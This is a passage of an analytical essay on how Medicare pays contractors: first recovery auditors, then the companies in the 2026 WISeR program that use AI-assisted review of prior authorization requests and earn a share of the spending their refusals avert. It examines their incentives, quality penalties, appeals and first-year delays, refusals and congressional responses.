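The most important measure is the share of all denials that providers overturn. By CMS's counts it was low, roughly 9% in fiscal year 2013, but that figure leaves out denials that providers never contested and appeals that were still undecided. Many appeals were undecided. Providers filed about 500,000 first-level appeals that year. Judges are generally supposed to rule within 90 days, and CMS concedes that they usually took longer. In 2013 the office that runs the hearings temporarily suspended most new requests,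 Becker's Hospital Review reported. In 2014 CMS offered to settle hospitals' pending disputes over short inpatient stays by paying 68% of the disputed amount.

The backlog also weakened the requirement that auditors return their fee when a decision is overturned. Medicare holds off collecting from the provider during the first two levels of appeal, but not while the case waits for a judge. An auditor could therefore keep its fee throughout that wait.

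### The other restraints

After the 2005–08 trial, CMS also hired an outside contractor to check a random sample of each auditor's findings every month. In fiscal year 2015, all four auditors scored at least 95%. These scores are compatible with the high success rate on appeal, because the contractor checks all kinds of findings, while providers presumably appeal the weakest ones. A poor score could damage an auditor's rating for future federal contracts and might end its work, but CMS doesn't describe any deduction from the fee. The sample contained only claims on which the auditor had found an error, so it could reveal unjustified denials but not missed errors. The inspector general found that CMS's evaluations did not cover all of the contract's requirements.

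CMS limits how many patient files an auditor can request from a provider in 45 days. CMS says this encourages auditors to choose the claims most likely to be wrong, but an auditor paid a percentage has an incentive to choose by the chance of error multiplied by the size of the bill, which favors expensive hospital stays. In fiscal year 2014, such stays made up 84% of the money collected. CMS later required auditors to spread their requests across a provider's different types of bills, and since January 2016 it has adjusted each provider's limit based on its record of following the rules.

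CMS then tried to delay auditors' fees until appeals had advanced. In March 2015, a federal appeals court ruled that the payment terms CMS had proposed for new contracts violated federal purchasing rules, and CMS withdrew the proposals that June. It kept extending the old contracts, eventually to July 2016. The changes it listed for the last extension gave providers 30 days to argue their case with the auditor before collection, but did not delay the fee.

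This supervision was expensive. In fiscal year 2015, CMS paid the auditors $20.3 million and spent $75.6 million administering the program, including the first two levels of appeal but not the hearings before judges. The program returned $141.9 million to Medicare that year, on total costs of $95.9 million. Two years earlier, it had returned more than $3 billion on costs of $454.1 million, according to The O&P EDGE (2014).

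### Why recoveries collapsed

Recoveries rose from $92.3 million to $3.75 billion in three years while the returned fee and the outside checks were in place. These safeguards may have made the auditors more careful, but they didn't keep the program from growing.

Recoveries fell after CMS restricted what the auditors could review. Much of their income had come from reviewing short admissions, which Wright and colleagues suspect pushed hospitals toward observation stays. In August 2013 CMS barred them from these reviews for admissions starting that October, according to the legal news site JD Supra, and Congress extended the ban. Between fiscal years 2014 and 2015, collections on inpatient claims fell from $2.02 billion to $225 million, and CMS attributes most of the program's decline in recoveries to the ban.

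That may overstate the ban's effect. CMS had begun winding down the auditors' contracts in February 2014, and that summer it stopped them from sending in claims for collection. When it allowed them to resume, it limited how many reviews they could do on each topic. Inpatient collections fell by 89%, while collections on all other claims, which the ban didn't affect, fell by about 64% over the same period. If inpatient collections had also fallen by 64%, they would have been about $730 million, so on this rough comparison the ban explains about $500 million of the $1.8 billion drop and the wind-down explains the rest. Either way, recoveries fell because CMS took work away from the auditors, not because the auditors responded to a penalty.

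CMS also tried having the auditors review claims before Medicare paid them. From September 2012, they reviewed certain claims in eleven states and earned their percentage of the payments they prevented. Medicare's claims system picked the cases, so the auditors couldn't search for the most profitable ones. Reviews stopped in early 2014, after preventing $192.8 million in payments. CMS called the savings modest, said this was partly because the auditors couldn't choose their own claims, and let the trial end.

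## How Medicare pays AI companies to review treatment requests

In January 2026 Medicare went back to paying private reviewers a share of the spending they prevent, and this time they can refuse a treatment before the patient has had it. The program, WISeR, runs until the end of 2031. CMS's contract with the reviewing companies includes a balancing metric, a quality score for accuracy and speed, but the worst possible score cuts a company's pay by only a tenth. CMS relies more on other rules to keep companies from profiting from wrong refusals. Mainly, it withholds or takes back the payment when a doctor gets a refusal reversed, but this doesn't help a patient who gives up after the first refusal.

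### Six companies and two routes to a decision

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued CMS for the program's records, which include applications from 66 companies. CMS chose six and assigned each a state. According to CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Provider Factsheet*, Cohere Health reviews requests in Texas, Genzeon in New Jersey, Humata Health in Oklahoma, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington and Zyter in Arizona. The companies decide requests for about a dozen kinds of treatment that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections in the spine, fusion of neck vertebrae, knee arthroscopy for arthritis and implanted nerve stimulators. They apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. The program covers people in traditional Medicare, not private Medicare Advantage plans, and excludes emergency care.

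CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the rulebook for the six companies, describes two routes. In the first, prior authorization, the doctor asks for approval before treating the patient. The company normally has three days to answer, or two if waiting could endanger the patient's life or health. An approval lasts 120 days. If the company refuses (CMS's word is "non-affirmation"), the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. The doctor can also treat the patient anyway and bill Medicare, which will deny the claim.

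On the second route, pre-payment review, the doctor treats the patient without requesting approval first. The regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills holds the bill and passes it to the AI company, which requests the medical records. The doctor has 45 days to send them, and the company then has three days to decide. If no records arrive, the contractor denies the bill.

Software may approve a prior authorization request on its own, but a human clinician has to review every refusal.

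### What a refusal earns

The company earns nothing for an approval and has no fixed fee. For each refusal that stands, CMS pays it

payment = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The benchmark is an estimate of the spending a refusal averted. For each service, CMS averages what Medicare paid for the whole visit over the previous twelve months, including most other items billed for the same day but not the patient's share of the cost. CMS can use more recent claims if a new law or payment rule makes the old prices misleading. Because the benchmark is an average, a company earns no more for refusing a $9,000 treatment than a $2,000 treatment of the same kind. On the pre-payment route, CMS uses the actual bill, so companies earn more for refusing larger bills. On both routes, they earn more for refusing an expensive kind of treatment than a cheap one. They can't seek out expensive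 cases, as the recovery auditors could, but they can choose which of their cases to examine most closely.

The discount removes savings that Medicare would have made without WISeR. For each service in each state, it equals the share of claims that Medicare's contractors denied as medically unnecessary in 2025.

Suppose a service has a benchmark of $4,000 and a discount of 10%. The averted spending is then $3,600, and a quarter of that is $900. The quality multiplier reduces the $900 as follows.

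| Quality score | Multiplier | Payment for one refusal | Paid refusals needed to earn $900,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 to 100 | 100% | $900 | 1,000 |
| 60 to 84 | 95% | $855 | 1,053 |
| Below 60 | 90% | $810 | 1,112 |

Some reports give a lower rate than 25%. When EFF announced its lawsuit in March 2026, it said the companies could get as much as 20% of the savings. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* and *WISeR Under Scrutiny*, a note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, repeat the figure. CMS changed the payment method in December 2025 by amending its agreements with the companies, so the 20% figure may come from earlier terms. The deductions don't explain the difference, because a company with a good score and a small discount keeps nearly 25%. The guide in force since May 2026 sets the rate at 25% for every service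 and state.

The formula leaves out what Medicare later spends on a patient who was refused treatment. A patient who cannot have an injection for back pain may have surgery or take more painkillers instead. CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications (RFA)* (2025) lists both as signs of trouble to watch for, but states that the companies are not accountable for the total cost of care. If half the refused patients in the example went on to have another treatment costing $3,000, Medicare's average saving per refusal, after paying the company, would fall from $2,700 to $1,200, while the company would still earn $900.

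The company also earns nothing when a doctor stops requesting unsuitable procedures, although that may be the best result for Medicare and patients. CMS requires the companies to teach doctors the coverage rules and to suggest alternatives when they refuse a request. But each doctor who learns to send only sound requests brings the company less income, so Holmstrom and Milgrom would expect a vendor to neglect this kind of unpaid task.

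### A score that can cost a tenth of the pay

Each quarter, CMS calculates the quality score as the percentage of available points a company earned. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a short summary for the public, describes the score as reflecting accuracy and timeliness. CMS judges accuracy by auditing whether decisions follow Medicare's coverage rules.

The three steps leave wide ranges in which the score doesn't affect payment. A company loses the same amount at a score of 59 as at zero, and is paid the same at 85 as at 100. For a company with $900,000 in refusals in a quarter, falling from 85 to 84 costs $45,000, falling from 84 to 60 costs nothing more, and falling from 60 to 59 costs another $45,000. If a company does so badly in January and February that it can't get back to 60 by the end of March, it loses nothing more under this formula for a bad March.

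A company can easily make up for even the lowest score by refusing more requests. Suppose it decides 5,000 requests in a quarter and correctly refuses 1,000 of them. At the lowest multiplier, 90%, it needs about 11% more paid refusals to earn as much as it would have with a perfect score. It could get them by wrongly refusing 112 of the 4,000 requests it should have approved, or fewer than 3%, as long as those refusals aren't overturned. It might not even get the lowest score, because if it made no other mistakes, about 98% of its decisions would be correct, and an audit of a random sample would probably find it very accurate. In the 100-hour example, the multiplier had to fall below 50% to make rushing unprofitable, far lower than WISeR's minimum of 90%.

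The Participant Guide leaves the scoring of each measure to a separate Data Reporting Guide, which CMS released to EFF in 2026 during the lawsuit. EFF also reported from that document that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5% to 10%.

Combining both measures into one score also lets a company make up for poor accuracy with speed, and points for speed are probably easier for a software company to earn. The Participant Guide gives no weights, but if accuracy and timeliness counted for 50 points each, a company that met every deadline would need only 35 of the 50 accuracy points to receive full pay. If accuracy counted for 70 points and timeliness for 30, a company with perfect accuracy could miss every deadline and lose only 5%. A buyer who wants both would have to set a minimum for each.

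The deadline does favor patients in one way. Software can approve a request in seconds, while a refusal has to wait for a clinician, so a company that is running late can catch up fastest by approving requests, much as English emergency departments did by admitting patients. But CMS also allows a company to refuse a request for technical errors or missing documents. The guide's conditions for payment don't distinguish these refusals from refusals on medical grounds, as long as the request included the few details CMS needs to calculate the payment. If the doctor never sends the missing documents, the company keeps its $900.

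The 72-hour limit also doesn't cover all of the patient's wait. It applies to the AI company, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A doctor who sends the request to the regional contractor may wait longer, because the contractor has to forward the request and send back the answer.

CMS applies the quality score when it settles a quarter's payments, no earlier than 120 days after the quarter ends. Before then, usually by the end of the second month after the quarter, it can pay half of the projected total in advance, with no quality adjustment. For the first quarter of 2026, a company with $900,000 in projected payments could have received $450,000 by the end of May whatever its accuracy. At the final settlement, the lowest score would reduce its total to $810,000 and the remaining payment to $360,000. Poor work in January therefore wouldn't reduce the company's pay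 until late July at the earliest. The advance also counts refusals that doctors may still get reversed, and the company later has to return any excess.

### How doctors' satisfaction dropped out of the pay formula

In its June 2025 request for applications, CMS planned to measure more than accuracy and speed. It described a survey of doctors, suppliers and patients, similar to the satisfaction surveys hospitals use. The survey would ask whether it was easy to submit a request, whether the requirements and the reasons for the decision were clear, and whether the answer came in time. Some of the results would count toward the quality score. CMS also planned to track hospitalizations, emergency visits and deaths, but only to monitor the program, not to set anyone's pay.

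CMS announced the six companies that November, and its factsheet naming them still lists doctors' experience, along with timeliness and accuracy, among the measures that adjust pay. CMS's later payment summary lists only accuracy and timeliness, though CMS says there that it may use other measures in the future. EFF also describes the score as covering only accuracy and timeliness. On this evidence, a company loses no pay under the current formula for leaving doctors' calls unanswered or explaining its refusals badly.

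Dropping the survey had little effect on payment, because it would have shared the same 10% with the other measures. The survey would also have been a flawed measure of wrong refusals. A doctor may be as annoyed by a correct refusal as by a wrong one, so the survey would have rewarded approving everything, much as doctors feared that Medicare's question about pain control rewarded prescribing opioids. But it would have included patients' views, and the two remaining measures don't show what happens to a patient after a refusal. Accuracy here means that the decision followed the coverage rules.

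### What a wrong refusal is worth

In its answers to frequently asked questions, CMS argues that companies don't profit from wrongly refusing requests. Besides the clinician's review, it gives four reasons: audits lower the quality score, the company bears the cost of every repeat review, it earns only one payment per patient however often the doctor resubmits, and it loses the payment if the doctor or patient wins an appeal.

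These reasons can be tested by asking what a company can expect to earn from refusing a patient who should have had the treatment. In the running example, with a full quality score, that is

expected pay = $900 × (1 − chance of a reversal that cancels the payment)

A refusal can be reversed in two ways. The doctor can resubmit the request within 120 days and get it approved, or the patient can have the treatment and win an appeal against the denied bill.

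Resubmission is the more useful of the two for patients, because it is free and can happen before the treatment, but it has gaps. If the doctor resubmits after 120 days, CMS treats the request as a new case. The company keeps its $900 for the first refusal even if it now approves the treatment, and it can earn a second payment if it refuses again. CMS also counts a request as a resubmission only if it comes from the same doctor or supplier, so approval through a different doctor doesn't cancel the first payment, and refusing that doctor's request could earn the company a second one. That doesn't fit well with CMS's promise of a single payment per patient for a given service. In 2025 CMS proposed holding the payment for up to a year if a doctor resubmitted, but the current guide has only the 120-day hold.

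A refusal before treatment is not a formal decision about payment, so nobody can appeal it. To get a decision that can be appealed, the doctor must give the patient a written notice that Medicare probably won't pay, provide the treatment, send the bill and have Medicare deny it. Medicare also refuses to pay for services associated with the refused one, which makes going ahead riskier. The patients who reach an appeal are therefore mainly those whose doctor is willing to risk not being paid, or who can risk paying the bill themselves.

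The appeal process can't help anyone else who was wrongly refused. Some of these patients cancel, accept a different treatment, or live with the pain. Others may become too ill for the procedure or die while waiting. None of them has a denied bill, so the company keeps its payment once the 120 days have passed. In CMS's records, these cases look the same as correct refusals that led a patient to avoid a useless operation.

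To see how much this limits the clawback, suppose doctors get 40% of wrong refusals reversed by resubmitting in time. Of the remaining patients, one in ten has the treatment anyway, and half of those win an appeal. The company can then expect

$900 × 0.6 × 0.95 = $513

Even if every patient who went ahead without approval won an appeal, the expected pay would still be $486, because appeals can take back pay only for those patients. These rates are invented, and nobody has yet published the true ones for WISeR. Appeals will probably be rare, since providers at first contested few of the recovery auditors' denials, even though they had already given the treatment and lost the money.

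The clawback should work better on the pre-payment route, where the patient has already had the treatment and the doctor is waiting for payment. Every wrong denial there can lead to an appeal. The guide also sets no time limit for CMS to take back the company's payment, which it does by deducting the amount from the next payment or demanding it from the company. But the company, like the recovery auditors, returns only what it earned on that case and pays no penalty.

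Unpaid repeat reviews cost the company money, but how much they restrain it depends on the price of the treatment. Suppose refusing a request costs the company $150 more than approving it, because of the clinician's time and later reviews. If the company earns $900 for a refusal, a wrong refusal is profitable on average unless the chance of reversal is above 83%. For a service with a benchmark of $400, the payment would be $90, and the company would lose money on a refusal even if nobody challenged it. So this rule protects patients who need inexpensive treatments but does little for those who need a nerve stimulator or spinal surgery. CMS chose services with enough volume or cost to affect spending.

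### Clinicians, audits and the threat of removal

The first safeguard CMS mentions is that a clinician reviews each refusal. This prevents a company from refusing thousands of requests by software alone, and professional duty may restrain a doctor or nurse, as it probably did under the readmissions penalty. But the clinicians work for the company that earns the fee, and they would satisfy the rule even if they agreed with nearly every proposed refusal. They also see each case after the software has assessed it, and EFF points to research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions.

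CMS's audits could catch such a clinician, since they check decisions against the coverage rules whether or not anyone has complained. They are the only restraint in the contract that can reach the patients who gave up. But under the Participant Guide, payment doesn't depend on passing an audit. If auditors find a refusal wrong, the company's accuracy score falls, which can cost it at most 10%, but the guide doesn't cancel the payment for that refusal. If CMS canceled that payment and charged the company for similar errors that its sample missed, the company would lose money for wrong refusals that no one appealed.

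CMS also limits how many doctors the companies review. A doctor who has sent at least ten requests and had 90% of them approved becomes exempt for at least a year, and the company then earns nothing from that doctor's cases. A company may set the required approval rate below 90% but not above it. CMS planned the first exemptions for July 2026, but in Ohio they will start only in early 2027, according to Innovaccer's slides in the Ohio State Medical Association's *CMS WISeR Program* (2026).

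The company whose income depends on refusals also decides who qualifies for an exemption. A second refusal is enough to disqualify a doctor with ten requests. The company probably has little incentive to refuse requests just to prevent exemptions, though, because doctors with high approval rates are the least profitable to review. If a doctor sends 100 requests and 90 are approved, the company earns at most $9,000 at $900 a refusal, and it has to pay for 100 reviews.

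Exemptions will also make the companies' figures harder to interpret. Suppose the company that refuses 1,000 of 5,000 requests exempts doctors who account for 1,500 requests and 75 refusals. Its refusal rate rises from 20% to 26%, though it decides cases the same way as before. Anyone comparing refusal rates before and after the exemptions will have to use the same doctors in both periods.

The strongest restraint is outside the payment formula. For poor performance, CMS can demand a corrective action plan, withhold payments or remove a company from the program. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reported that CMS had sent warning letters to four of the six companies by March. Removal puts more money at risk than any other term in the contract. A company earning $900,000 a quarter has $7.2 million in revenue at stake over the two years from January 2027 to the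 end of its first agreement. If its conduct made removal 1.25 percentage points more likely, the expected loss would be $90,000, equal to the largest quality penalty for a quarter.

Whether the threat works depends on whether CMS would carry it out. Each state has only one company, so removing it would leave nobody to review requests there until CMS appointed another, although other companies want the work, judging by the 66 applications. CMS also gains from refusals. In the $4,000 example, Medicare keeps $2,700 of the averted spending for each refusal that stands, whether or not the refusal was correct, while the patient bears any harm. But CMS has a reason to care about that harm, because the law behind the program allows it to test ways of cutting spending only if they preserve or improve the quality of care. CMS has promised an independent evaluation of both spending and quality.

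## The first year of Medicare's AI review program

By early December 2026, no audit result, reversal rate or quality score had become public for any of the six WISeR companies. Most of the evidence about the program's first year comes from roughly 1,800 pages of government records that EFF obtained through its lawsuit. The rest comes from a hospital survey, the companies' own figures and one academic study. This evidence leaves little doubt that companies often answered late, but it isn't enough to determine how often they wrongly refused treatment. When companies fell short, CMS sent letters and demanded corrective action plans. Nobody has reported that the quality multiplier changed any company's behavior.

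### Late answers

The 72-hour limit took effect for the companies' online portals on January 5, 2026, and CMS announced that missing it would lead to corrective action. A month later, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey company, that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days, Hanson reported from the released records. EFF found one request in the status reports that had gone unanswered for 83 days.

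The most detailed figures on waits come from Washington State, where Virtix Health reviews requests. In April the state's hospital association surveyed 16 hospitals, and Senator Maria Cantwell's office published the results in *New Medicare Scheme Uses AI and New Prior Authorization Requirement*. Patients were waiting four to eight weeks for procedures that had taken about two. At the University of Washington's hospitals, approvals took 15 to 20 days on average, at least five times the limit, and nearly 100 patients were waiting for steroid injections in the spine. Urgent requests took as long as routine ones.

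These figures have weaknesses. Cantwell opposes the program, and her report is inconsistent about whether the four to eight weeks end with the approval or with the procedure. The university said its approvals took one to three days before WISeR, but traditional Medicare required no approval for most of these treatments, so it's unclear what that figure describes. Even so, CMS itself found delays of several weeks in New Jersey.

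CMS told Congress that early data showed the companies deciding within one to about three days. Suzan DelBene, a Washington Democrat, and 30 other members of the House objected in a June letter, published by the Office of Rep. Suzan DelBene (2026), that this appeared to cover only the time until the company decided. A doctor also has to receive a tracking number before billing Medicare. Both sides may be right, because a company can decide a case on time and still leave the patient waiting for weeks. CMS wrote to Zyter, the Arizona company, after learning that it had sent no decision letters. Zyter replied that the problem was technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. England's published 12-hour waits had a similar gap, since they began only at the decision to admit. A buyer should therefore measure the time until the doctor receives the answer.

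Other delays don't count toward the 72 hours. Doctors told the House members that they waited up to 90 minutes on the phone to schedule a talk with a company clinician about a refusal, and that the talk took place a week or more later. In Washington, the hospital association told Howie (2026), in *Washington seniors face denied, delayed care under AI Medicare review program*, that Virtix's portal showed a request only to the employee who had submitted it, so nobody else at the hospital could follow up if that person was out sick. A Tulsa radiologist said that Medicare was paying six to eight weeks late, according to a KFF Health News investigation reprinted by Local News Matters. In April a Zyter executive acknowledged a payment backlog going back to January.

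### More refusals than approvals in Washington

Two of the companies refused more than 20,000 prior authorization requests in the first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved, according to EFF. By contrast, Innovaccer, which reviews requests in Ohio, said in August slides for the Ohio State Medical Association that it was approving about 80% of cases. It had logged 45,000 cases since May, dismissed 22% of them for reasons such as a billing code outside the program, and was waiting for medical records on another 15%, so the 80% must be a share of the cases it had decided. If it had decided all the rest, it had made about 28,000 decisions, including some 5,700 refusals.

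The wide gap between the two companies needs explaining, because they review the same kinds of treatment. But a refusal rate doesn't show which company is wrong. If half of the requests in Washington failed Medicare's coverage rules, a company that refused half of them could be deciding every case correctly. A company that wrongly refuses five requests in 100 harms fewer patients than one that wrongly refuses ten, even if the first refuses 50 in total and the second only 20. The companies' figures also cover different periods. Virtix's cover the months when doctors were first documenting these treatments for advance review, while Innovaccer's start in May.

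Repeat requests can also inflate the count of refusals. Suppose a company reviews requests for 100 patients and approves 60 the first time. Doctors resubmit the other 40, and the company refuses them all again. On the third attempt it approves 30 and refuses 10. The company has now issued 90 refusals and 90 approvals, although only 10 of the 100 patients ended up without approval. It earns a payment on at most those 10.

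The chief executive of Humata Health, the Oklahoma company, told KFF Health News that its software gives an "immediate yes" in 88% of cases where the clinical data support approval. This figure measures how often Humata approves sound requests immediately, so it shouldn't be read as the share of all requests that it approves.

To find the number of wrong refusals, independent clinicians would have to decide a random sample of cases again without knowing the company's decisions. The sample would need to include approvals as well, or a company could look accurate by approving every doubtful case. CMS says that it audits the companies' decisions, and DelBene and her colleagues asked when it would publish the first audit and how many refusals doctors had got reversed. EFF's and Hanson's accounts of the released records include neither audit results nor the number of reversals.

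DelBene's letter cites reversal rates from private Medicare Advantage plans, not from WISeR. The health department's inspector general reported in 2018 that 75% of appealed refusals were overturned, and in 2026 that the rate was 95% for care after a hospital stay. These rates show that insurers can refuse many sound requests, but they don't provide an estimate for WISeR because they cover only appealed refusals in a different program.

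Some refusals look like plain errors. The Tulsa radiologist said the company refused a spinal procedure because of numbness, though he had documented four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor requested a neck injection for a patient and received a refusal about the middle of the back. Doctors suspect that the AI garbles records or invents details, though Humata's chief executive said he hadn't heard of any such case. The Washington State Medical Association told Howie that some doctors doubt a trained physician reviews the refusals.

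Virtix refused a spinal injection for Michael Edgerly, a 78-year-old retired mailman in Washington, on March 4 and approved it on March 30, more than seven weeks after the first request, according to Cantwell's report. While he waited, he was in too much pain to drive or leave the house. Virtix lost its fee because it reversed the refusal, as CMS intended under WISeR's payment rule, but the rule did not address the delay.

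### The company that planned to approve everything

About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software would not be fully working or tested in time. It blamed changing requirements, unclear decision-making and too little time to test the system with doctors. Until the software was ready, it said, it would automatically approve every prior authorization request, which its pay formula gave it no reason to do. It called this "the only path available" because CMS had refused to delay the start.

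A company paid only for refusals was proposing to earn almost nothing. This is good evidence that the payment formula doesn't determine everything a vendor does, but the choice also had practical reasons. A refusal requires a clinician, medical records and a reason that will hold up on review, while an automatic approval requires very little. Without working software, the company would have had to hire many reviewers or let requests pile up. Refusing everything would have been easy to detect and could have lost the company its place in a six-year program. Giving up a few months of fees was probably the cheapest option.

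It's unclear how long Innovaccer approved requests this way. Patients in Ohio still had to wait despite the plan. In March, doctors there complained of going weeks without an answer, and one said some cases had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. By August, Innovaccer was receiving 80 to 100 calls and messages every weekday, 70% of them about the status of a request.

### Telling a rushed launch from a bad incentive

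One way to separate problems caused by the payment terms from those caused by the launch is to ask whether they would have arisen if CMS had paid the companies a fixed fee. Late letters and broken portals almost certainly would have. A company earns nothing from a request it hasn't decided, so it has no reason to want a backlog. CMS announced the program in June 2025 and started it about six months later. Zyter joined about a month after the others, and Humata's chief executive called the schedule aggressive. Most of the delays in early 2026 therefore seem to have come from the launch.

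The pay formula may still have prolonged these problems. Staff who answer doctors' calls or fix a portal cost money and bring in no fees, and a company that misses the deadline on most requests loses at most a tenth of its pay. A fixed fee would also have given a company little reason to hire those staff, so the weak penalty is a bigger cause than the share of savings.

The refusals are harder to explain. A company paid per refusal would be expected to refuse too much, but so would a badly prepared one with incomplete files and reviewers new to the rules. Refusals caused by the launch should become rarer as doctors and reviewers learn, while those caused by the incentive should persist. Because the fee rises with the price, the incentive should also produce more wrong refusals for expensive treatments than for cheap ones, which a bad launch should not. Refusal rates by month and by treatment,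 checked against an audit, would settle much of the question.

Virtix Health set the bar for exempting doctors from review at an 80% approval rate, below CMS's maximum of 90%, and notified those who qualified on June 1, according to its *WISeR Model* page. Virtix therefore gives up refusals on as many as one in five of these doctors' requests, which doesn't fit the picture of a company trying to refuse as much as possible. But Virtix is also missing its deadlines, which gives it good reason to reduce its workload.

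### Letters instead of deductions

CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March, and one of them again about six months into the program.

| Company | CMS's complaint | The company's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Genzeon (New Jersey), February 6 | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter | Took "full responsibility"; said it had resolved most causes |
| Innovaccer (Ohio), February 20 | Portal still not working after a one-month extension | None in the released records |
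| Zyter (Arizona), February 27 | No decision letters sent; possibly inadequate handling of complaints | Blamed a "compressed onboarding timeline"; said it met deadlines as of February 28 |
| Virtix (Washington), March 17 | Blank or incomplete letters; "denial patterns that raise questions" | None in the released records |
| Virtix, by July | Missed the 72-hour limit | Not public |

Innovaccer received the strongest warning. CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold payments if the company missed its deadlines. No report has shown that CMS withheld any payments.

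The second action against Virtix became public in the summer. CMS required a corrective action plan because the company had missed the 72-hour limit for both prior authorization and reviews of bills after treatment. Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026), a law firm alert, notes that the finding concerned the company's operations and not the accuracy of its AI. CMS had questioned Virtix's refusals in March, but the outcome is not public. Lateness can be proved by comparing two dates, which is much easier than proving a refusal wrong, because that requires a clinician willing to overrule another.

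The quality multiplier could not have contributed to any of this, because the score for January to March couldn't reduce anyone's pay before late July, and CMS had sent all of these letters by then. Later settlements may have included deductions, but neither CMS nor the companies have disclosed any.

Innovaccer's case also shows a weakness in the design. A multiplier reduces pay by a percentage, and a company that approves everything has almost no pay to reduce. CMS could have given Innovaccer the lowest possible score for its missing portal, and it would have cost the company only a trivial amount. The threat to withhold payments was also weak while the company was refusing few requests, though it would have mattered more once the fees began to arrive. Only the threat of removal, or a dollar charge for each late answer, would have put money at risk from the first day.

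It is unclear how well the letters worked. Genzeon and Zyter reported improvements soon after receiving them, but Zyter was still explaining its payment backlog in April. Virtix told Howie in May that the program had "presented challenges that have tested existing provider workflows", as any pilot would. It did not answer follow-up questions about how it was fixing them. That month it also held a webinar for Washington doctors, for which about 185 people signed up, and did not answer their written questions.

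Abe Sutton, who runs the CMS center in charge of WISeR, said that the program aimed to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care, and that Zyter's backlog was being resolved. Mehmet Oz, the head of CMS, had said before the launch that the purpose was "not to deny care". The agency has a real problem to solve, since the inspector general found that Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, products for wounds that won't heal, had risen nearly 700% in two years. But Sutton also acknowledged that only a small percentage of doctors commit waste, fraud or abuse. This means that most of the doctors who now have to request approval are not the ones CMS is worried about.

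### Fewer treatments, for unknown reasons

The first study of WISeR's effects appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University used electronic health records to compare use of the targeted treatments in the six states and the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it. The University of Minnesota's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* reports that, relative to other states, use of spinal steroid injections, the most common of the treatments, fell by 15%, and use of the rest fell by about 20%.

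CMS had planned to include a few more treatments but left them out. Their use didn't change significantly, which suggests that the reviews caused the drop in use of the reviewed treatments. The raw figures in Levin-Scherz (2026), *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, are a reason for some caution about the size of that effect. Injections fell by 7% in the six states and rose by 14% elsewhere, so much of the difference comes from growth outside the six states. The omitted treatments also fell by 2% in the six states and rose by 5% elsewhere. That seven-point gap could be chance, but it is a third as large as the gap for injections.

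The reduction in injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second, and the reduction in other treatments shrank from 21% to 18%. The researchers think this happened because the companies and doctors were working out the new process, or because doctors were learning what the reviewers wanted. Delays probably contributed as well. An injection delayed from February to May lowers the first quarter's count and raises the second's, even though the program didn't prevent it.

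The other treatments, which include costly implants, may have recovered more slowly because the pay formula led companies to examine expensive requests more closely. The difference could also be because doctors who give spinal injections send many requests and so would learn the rules fastest. The study doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether the patients who went without treatment needed it.

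The program's financial effect is small. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model* (2026), by the health policy research organization KFF, predicted a modest impact in the first year. About 207,500 people in the six states had one of the targeted treatments in 2024. Nationally, these treatments cost Medicare $12.3 billion that year, but skin substitutes accounted for $10.3 billion of that, mainly because their average price had risen by 820% in five years. Prior authorization doesn't affect prices. In January 2026, CMS separately set a fixed national rate for skin substitutes, which it expects to cut spending on them by nearly 90%.

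That leaves about $2 billion a year for all the other treatments. The six states have a fifth of the patients. If they also account for a fifth of this spending, Medicare spends about $400 million a year there, and a reduction of 15% to 20% would save $60 million to $80 million a year before subtracting payments to the companies and the cost of extra appeals. The new fixed rate should save roughly $9 billion compared with 2024.

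The price cut also weakened the incentive to refuse skin substitutes. A visit for one cost Medicare $21,200 on average in 2024, so a vendor paid a quarter of the averted spending would have earned about $5,300 per refusal. If the cost falls by 90% and CMS updates its benchmarks, the fee falls to about $530. The price cut did more to reduce the reward for a wrong refusal than the lowest quality score could.

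### Congress and the program's future

In May 2026 the GAO ruled on whether CMS should have submitted the program, WISeR, to Congress before starting it. The health department argued that its notice was only guidance and that WISeR changed no coverage rules. GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) rejected this because the regional contractors that pay Medicare's bills have to follow the AI companies' decisions, so the notice in effect gave those companies the power to decide. It also found that the companies' technology and pay could affect which claims Medicare approves, whereas the contractors receive only the cost of their reviews.

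The law required the GAO to consider possible effects in advance. It said the actual effects were still unclear, and it did not find that the companies had wrongly refused anyone. But its ruling allowed members of Congress to force a vote on repeal. On July 16 the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution by Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. The vote followed party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*).

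Opposition in the House has been less partisan. In June the Appropriations Committee, which has a Republican majority, voted unanimously to bar federal money from the program, according to *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a publication critical of the insurance industry. The committee had approved a similar ban in September 2025, but Congress dropped it from the final spending law. This year's bill stalled, and Congress passed a stopgap law that left WISeR running.

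The stopgap expires on December 11, 2026, which gives opponents a chance to put the ban into the next spending bill. Democrats take control of both chambers on January 3. Any ban they pass would still need President Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

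## AI customer service paid per resolved request

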